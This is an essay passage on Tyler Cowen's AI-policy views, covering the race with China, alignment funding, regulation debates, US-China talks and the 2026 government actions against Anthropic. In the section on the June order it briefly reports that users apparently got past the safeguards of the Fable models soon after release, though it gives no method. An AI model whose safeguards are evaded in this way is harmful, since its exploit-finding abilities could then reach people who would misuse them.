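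Aschenbrenner accepts that the United States must beat China, and thinks this is why it needs to solve alignment. He asks Cowen, who likes historical reasoning, to treat advanced AI as the most powerful weapon ever built, and draws two lessons from history. The first is that the free world must not lose. The second comes from the early Cold War, when false alarms, one reportedly set off by stray geese, nearly started a nuclear war. He argues that if the engineers building nuclear missiles had said they were unsure how to aim or control them, nobody would have replied that the Soviets were building missiles too. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 per cent over twenty years, far below Alexander's 33 per cent, and still thought it "scary high".

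In 2023 he wanted, rather than a pause, billions of dollars for alignment research, on the model of the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. He also wanted independent auditors whose safety checks a dangerous model would have to pass before release. He warned that if a company could say only that its superhuman system would "probably not" go haywire, public resistance would end up slowing the company down.

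That prediction has held up well. Parrack observes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and he suggests that a steadier pace might match or even beat a sprint. Cowen also favours alignment research, so he and Aschenbrenner differ mainly over whether control is a condition of winning, as Aschenbrenner believes, or one of the improvements that come as companies build.

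### Rules that pay for themselves

People often stretch the China argument to cover any regulation. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) challenges the claim that the United States should not regulate AI unless China does. He doesn't name Cowen, who makes a narrower case against delay and restrictive bills. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once oversaw federal regulation for the White House, starts with air pollution. Nobody says that Americans should have waited for China before passing the Clean Air Act, because cleaning up dirty air benefits the people who live near it whatever China does.

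Much AI regulation is of this kind. AI companies are already liable for fraud, libel and trespass, and it would be odd to suspend those laws until China adopted them. Sunstein imagines a federal commission that would build on existing law and go somewhat further, for instance on cybersecurity. He thinks the commission would be a good idea if it guarded against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. He admits that a rule against AI cyberattacks could backfire if it also delayed the AI that defends against them.

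Matt Reardon, a reader of his, pointed out that the current debate is less about whether any sensible rule exists than about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risk. He added that those rules do affect the most capable systems, where falling behind might be permanent. Reardon seems right, which limits Sunstein's reply to harms that a country can reduce by itself. Americans would gain little from a rule that only meant a global catastrophe started in a Chinese lab instead of an American one.

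Still, Sunstein's approach suggests that estimating how much time a rule would take off the American lead, as one would for a pause, is a better test than asking whether it "helps China". A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers might take days off a lead of several months, and requiring labs to secure their models could lengthen the lead. Cowen's argument is strong against a measure that would take half a year off the lead but weak against one that would take off a week, and he doesn't distinguish between them.

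### Whether China would agree

Cowen's examples only weakly support his claim that no cooperation is available. Reviving the World Trade Organization requires the consent of many governments, and stopping the war in Ukraine requires a country to give up something it is fighting for. An AI agreement could begin with two governments that both want to avoid an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union made such agreements while each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other.

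Aschenbrenner has a better reason for doubt. He argues that an arms agreement is stable if nobody can gain a decisive advantage by cheating. The reductions of the 1980s met that condition because both sides kept thousands of weapons, so a few more would not have changed much. A halt to AI development would not meet it, because better chips and algorithms make powerful models easier to build every year. Anyone who cheated could soon overtake those who had stopped.

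By 2026 several writers thought the United States could get China to show restraint if it pushed for it. The title of Hal Brands' commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), nearly contradicts Cowen's argument outright, but Brands adds the condition that a country considering pausing or pacing must get serious about making China reciprocate. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. The American lead in chips would make that threat credible. It also makes Aschenbrenner's problem lopsided, because China would have much more to fear from cheating than the United States, which could recover quickly.

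Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought regular contact between officials could keep problems from escalating. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

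Cowen was therefore wrong that no cooperation was on the table, but none of this slows either country down. The incident channel is close to what is needed under the Covid comparison, if the two sides ever use it candidly. Cowen has been right so far about limits on AI development itself, although American opposition is part of the obstacle. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

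Xi gave up little by saying this, since the country in second place gains most when everyone slows down. Chinese officials were less forthcoming about their own conduct at talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments to restrain it. But Cowen treated the absence of a deal as a fixed condition that American policy had to adapt to. The United States has not offered China something it wants, such as better access to chips, in exchange for verified limits, so nobody has yet tested whether China would accept such a trade.

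## The 2025 turn in US policy and Cowen's place among libertarians

In February 2025 the new Trump administration announced a policy close to the one Cowen had recommended since 2023, with few domestic restrictions on AI and a determination to lead the world in it. Vice President JD Vance presented it on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

### Vance in Paris

According to the transcript, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, the title of an earlier conference. He had four priorities:

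1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner that other countries chose.
2. The administration would oppose excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI would stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
4. AI would create jobs for American workers.

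Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help incumbents, and complained about what the European Union's privacy law costs small firms. He offered other countries a partnership, but warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. More than 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit, but the United States did not (Fortune, 2025).

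Free-market writers liked the speech. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of European regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without first asking an official. An editor at The Free Press, which publishes Cowen's columns, called it very good in the morning digest. Cowen seems not to have published a reaction.

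Critics paid more attention to the threat than to the offer. A London Business School commentary called the passage on partnership a beguiling way into "the reveal of the iron fist". Colli (2025), in *J.D. Vance and the Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a country with full control of such an important source of power will be tempted to justify that control as good for mankind.

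Cowen and Vance agree about incumbents, overregulation and American leadership, but they differ on how AI will affect workers. Vance had said that AI would never replace human beings. In February 2026 Cowen discussed the question with Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, who had helped design President Biden's controls on chip exports to China, on their podcast episode *AI With a Western Soul* (Sullivan and Finer, 2026). He expected new jobs to appear, but thought AI would be "quite bad for a lot of upper white-collar workers", and he worried about the politics that would follow.

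They also see ideological bias differently. Cowen thinks the best models have a Western, centre-left outlook because most good books and websites come from the West. He would prefer models a little further to the right, but he considers their Western outlook arguably the biggest gain in soft power in history, since people in China or North Korea who ask an AI for advice will get answers shaped by Western ideas. He also thinks developers would struggle to change the outlook much without making the models stupider. If so, a campaign against bias could damage one of America's advantages.

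### The Action Plan and the state laws

Vance had promised an AI action plan, and the White House published it in July 2025. According to AEI's *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, the 28-page document rejects managing AI through a comprehensive regulatory framework and focuses on faster innovation and new infrastructure. The commentary approves of pushing the technology forward and dealing with real harms as they emerge, which it calls "proactionary rather than precautionary". Supporters of the pause letter could also find things to like. Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, disliked the rhetoric but found the proposals far better than he had expected.

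Cowen seems to have written nothing about the plan when it appeared. Seven months later, he told Sullivan and Finer that he preferred Trump's AI policies to what the Democrats would have done. He singled out the effort to bring AI into government, though he had seen no gains from it yet, and credited the administration with some good work on energy supply.

This shows agreement, but there is little evidence that Cowen influenced the policy. The most plausible link is Dean Ball, whom EconTalk introduced as the plan's main staff drafter. Cowen had published Ball's critique of SB 1047 on his blog, but that shows only that he gave Ball a platform. The themes were also common by then. Brundage wrote in *Emergency blog post* that Vance's warnings about overregulation were roughly what people had expected.

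Earlier that summer, Republicans in Congress had tried to preempt state regulation of AI, meaning that a federal rule would override state laws on the subject. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* says the provision would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws of general application and tied it to federal broadband funding. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the institute's view, the provision would have wiped out nearly all state regulation aimed at AI without replacing it.

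Cowen's position on the moratorium is hard to infer. In 2024 he hoped that the rush of state bills would end in coordinated federal rules, but the moratorium offered preemption without federal rules. He told Sullivan and Finer that federalism, which he generally supports, "will harm us", but he was talking about local obstacles to building, not AI laws.

Adam Thierer of R Street has argued directly for a national approach. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he told Congress that American computing had flourished because lawmakers in the 1990s let it be "born free". He asked them to imagine that a California Computer Commission had licensed every part of it instead. The argument continued in October 2026, when the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* compared fifty sets of state rules to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine.

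### The reversals of 2026

The administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone acted against one of them twice in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that no company had publicly received that label before under the most likely statute, which applies only when officials have no less intrusive option. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* recounts that OpenAI then announced a deal containing the same two restrictions. That makes it hard to believe that the restrictions themselves were the danger.

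Cowen told Sullivan and Finer that the administration had politicised business, and that companies find it harder to survive when the government is "demanding political loyalty". He named Anthropic as the current case and said, "We might blow that."

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for everyone, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). *Fable 6*, a post on LessWrong, traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who found they could ask Fable to "fix this code" and alerted the White House.

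In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen wrote that such a move "could cripple AI progress in the U.S. and around the world". Officials believed that users had partly jailbroken Fable (got around its safeguards) and that Anthropic was unwilling to fix the problem. Anthropic denied both claims. Cowen thought it debatable how dangerous a partly jailbroken Fable would be. He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, which is relevant where the company's and the government's accounts conflict. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* gave the danger more credence, accepting that the new models were better at finding and exploiting security flaws and that users had apparently got past the safeguards soon after release.

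The outcome fits Cowen's method of building, releasing and correcting. Someone found a fault in a model already on the market, Anthropic extended its filters, and the models returned after twenty days. The interruption was too short to cripple anything, so his complaint is stronger as a warning about precedent, because officials had shown they could withdraw a model at a few hours' notice and without published criteria.

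Other free-market writers reacted much as he did. *The Once And Future Fable #2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ball as saying that the government had literally made his world "dumber". In Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), Nick Gillespie predicted that consumers would suffer most. He recalled Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg admitting in 2018 that a large company can cope with new rules more easily than a small one.

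But the order is awkward for everyone who opposes a federal AI law. In an earlier Bloomberg column, Cowen had argued against requiring AI makers to prove their systems harmless before getting a license. He wrote that the technology is too general, that some harms are the fault of users, and that licensing tends to turn into "bureaucratic or political squabbling". In June 2026 that squabbling occurred without a licensing law, when officials who lacked a statute on AI used one on exports. *Fable 6* argued that such fiascos would continue until a systematic regime replaced ad hoc decisions. By September Trump was saying that AI needed no regulation at all. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called him a fool for saying so, but also did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

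### State capacity libertarianism

Cowen's anger at the June order is typical of libertarians, but he wants more from government than most of them do. On 1 January 2020 he published a blog post on what he called state capacity libertarianism. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do. In the post, as quoted by New Savanna (2020), Cowen said that the libertarian movement was "pretty much hollowed out" and that its old form could not deal well with several major problems, above all climate change.

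Isegoria's *A strong state is distinct from a very large or tyrannical state* (2020) reproduces the post's first propositions. Cowen begins with the power of markets and capitalism, then argues that capitalism and individual rights needed a strong state to get started and that markets still need one. He says a strong state need not be large or tyrannical, and that it should treat maintaining and extending capitalism as one of its main duties. In a passage Kling quotes in *Should libertarians heart state capacity?*, Cowen adds that people who think this way are more favourable to infrastructure, science subsidies, nuclear power and space programmes than mainstream libertarians are.

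Kling, himself a libertarian economist, replied that officials have no "skin in the game", so they don't bear the consequences of their mistakes as investors do. David Henderson, writing for the Hoover Institution, complained that Cowen had listed eleven assertions and argued for hardly any of them. *Assessing State Capacity Libertarianism*, an article published by Cato, mentions another objection, from the economists Vincent Geloso and Alexander Salter. They attribute the absence of rich countries with weak states to survivorship bias. Such countries may have existed until stronger neighbours absorbed them, in which case the strong state did not create the wealth. This counts against Cowen's claim about growth, but it is also a reason to want a state that can defend itself, and his argument about AI and China is largely about defence.

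By Cowen's own standard, the Trump administration was doing badly. He told Sullivan and Finer that the government had lost a lot of talent and was doing a much worse job of funding science and keeping scientists. He also objected to corruption and to attempts to bully the courts. He hoped that good AI policy would matter more than all of this, but said he "wouldn't bet that way".

### Cowen and other free-market writers

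Like these writers, Cowen prefers trial and error to requiring permission first. Ronald Bailey of Reason defends trial and error, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute attacks the precautionary principle, under which a new technology is held back until someone has shown it to be safe. Thierer thinks existing law can handle most harms from AI. On the Cato Institute's podcast, Cochrane asked would-be regulators to name a market failure and show how a rule would correct it. He blamed vague fears for shutting off nuclear power for a generation.

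Cochrane and Cowen disagree about public money for research. Cochrane suspected that the organisers of "We Must Act Now" wanted subsidies for their own research, although he granted that governments have funded some basic research well. Cowen thinks the US government funds too little science, and he would set up a new agency for health research modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's office for high-risk projects. He has also paid for alignment work through his own fund.

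Cochrane and Cowen also differ, less obviously, over China. Cochrane welcomes the rivalry because competition between countries stops any one of them from shutting the technology down. He gives the example of fifteenth-century China, which had the best ships in the world and burned them because it considered them socially destabilizing. His argument doesn't depend on which country is ahead. Cowen wants the United States to be ahead, and he supported Biden's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a limit on trade that free-market economists would normally distrust.

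Some of Cowen's allies were disappointed that he signed "We Must Act Now". Henderson, in *This is something*, was troubled most by the word "steer", which sounded to him like government control. He was "somewhat disappointed" in Cowen and more so in Tabarrok, whom he considers the more free-market of the two. The podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, said that at least two signatories want developers to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Cowen had rejected that idea in his column on licensing, so he and those signatories must have read the statement very differently.

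Schlott and Cowen disagree even about the greatest danger from AI. Cowen gave his answer in March 2026, and Schlott (2026) gave a different one that September in a Cato post, *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*. Schlott is suspicious of any issue on which everyone suddenly becomes "very populist and passionate".

### A race and the power of the state

A libertarian can accept all of Cowen's arguments against regulation and still reject his argument for racing China. If AI determines which country dominates the world, a government has good reason to subsidise AI companies, then direct them and perhaps own them. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made a related argument against government equity stakes in AI firms, saying that America "cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*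 predicts that nationalisation would lead to cronyism and capture, and eventually a regulated monopoly.

A government that treats AI as a strategic asset will find grounds both for withholding chips from China and for withdrawing a product that Americans are already using. Cowen can reasonably say that these are different, but officials justified the June order on national security grounds and used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign rivals.

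He answered part of this objection in a March 2026 Free Press column and posted its ending in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026). The biggest risk, he wrote, is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He cited the Vietnam War as proof that the United States is not always a force for good, and feared it might behave worse with fewer constraints. He therefore wanted to combine fast technological progress and capitalism with careful military procurement and some of the suspicion of government found in the New Left and the libertarian anti-war movement. He admitted that these ideas were "not entirely consistent" and asked readers whether the country could combine them. According to a summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he also opposed nationalisation in the column because private companies built the best models, even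 in China, and because governments are bad at large software projects.

This is a stronger argument against state ownership than against milder control. The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic without owning it. Suspicion of government restrains no one unless courts, legislators or voters act on it, and Cowen does not say which of them should.

His interview with Sullivan and Finer contains a better reply, though he did not offer it as one. He said that a decisive American lead might last two or three years, like the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and that the country would do "not that much" with it before China caught up. An advantage of so little use could not justify nationalisation, equity stakes or sudden export orders. It could not justify much haste either, yet when Cowen argued against waiting in 2023, he called prolonging American dominance critically important.
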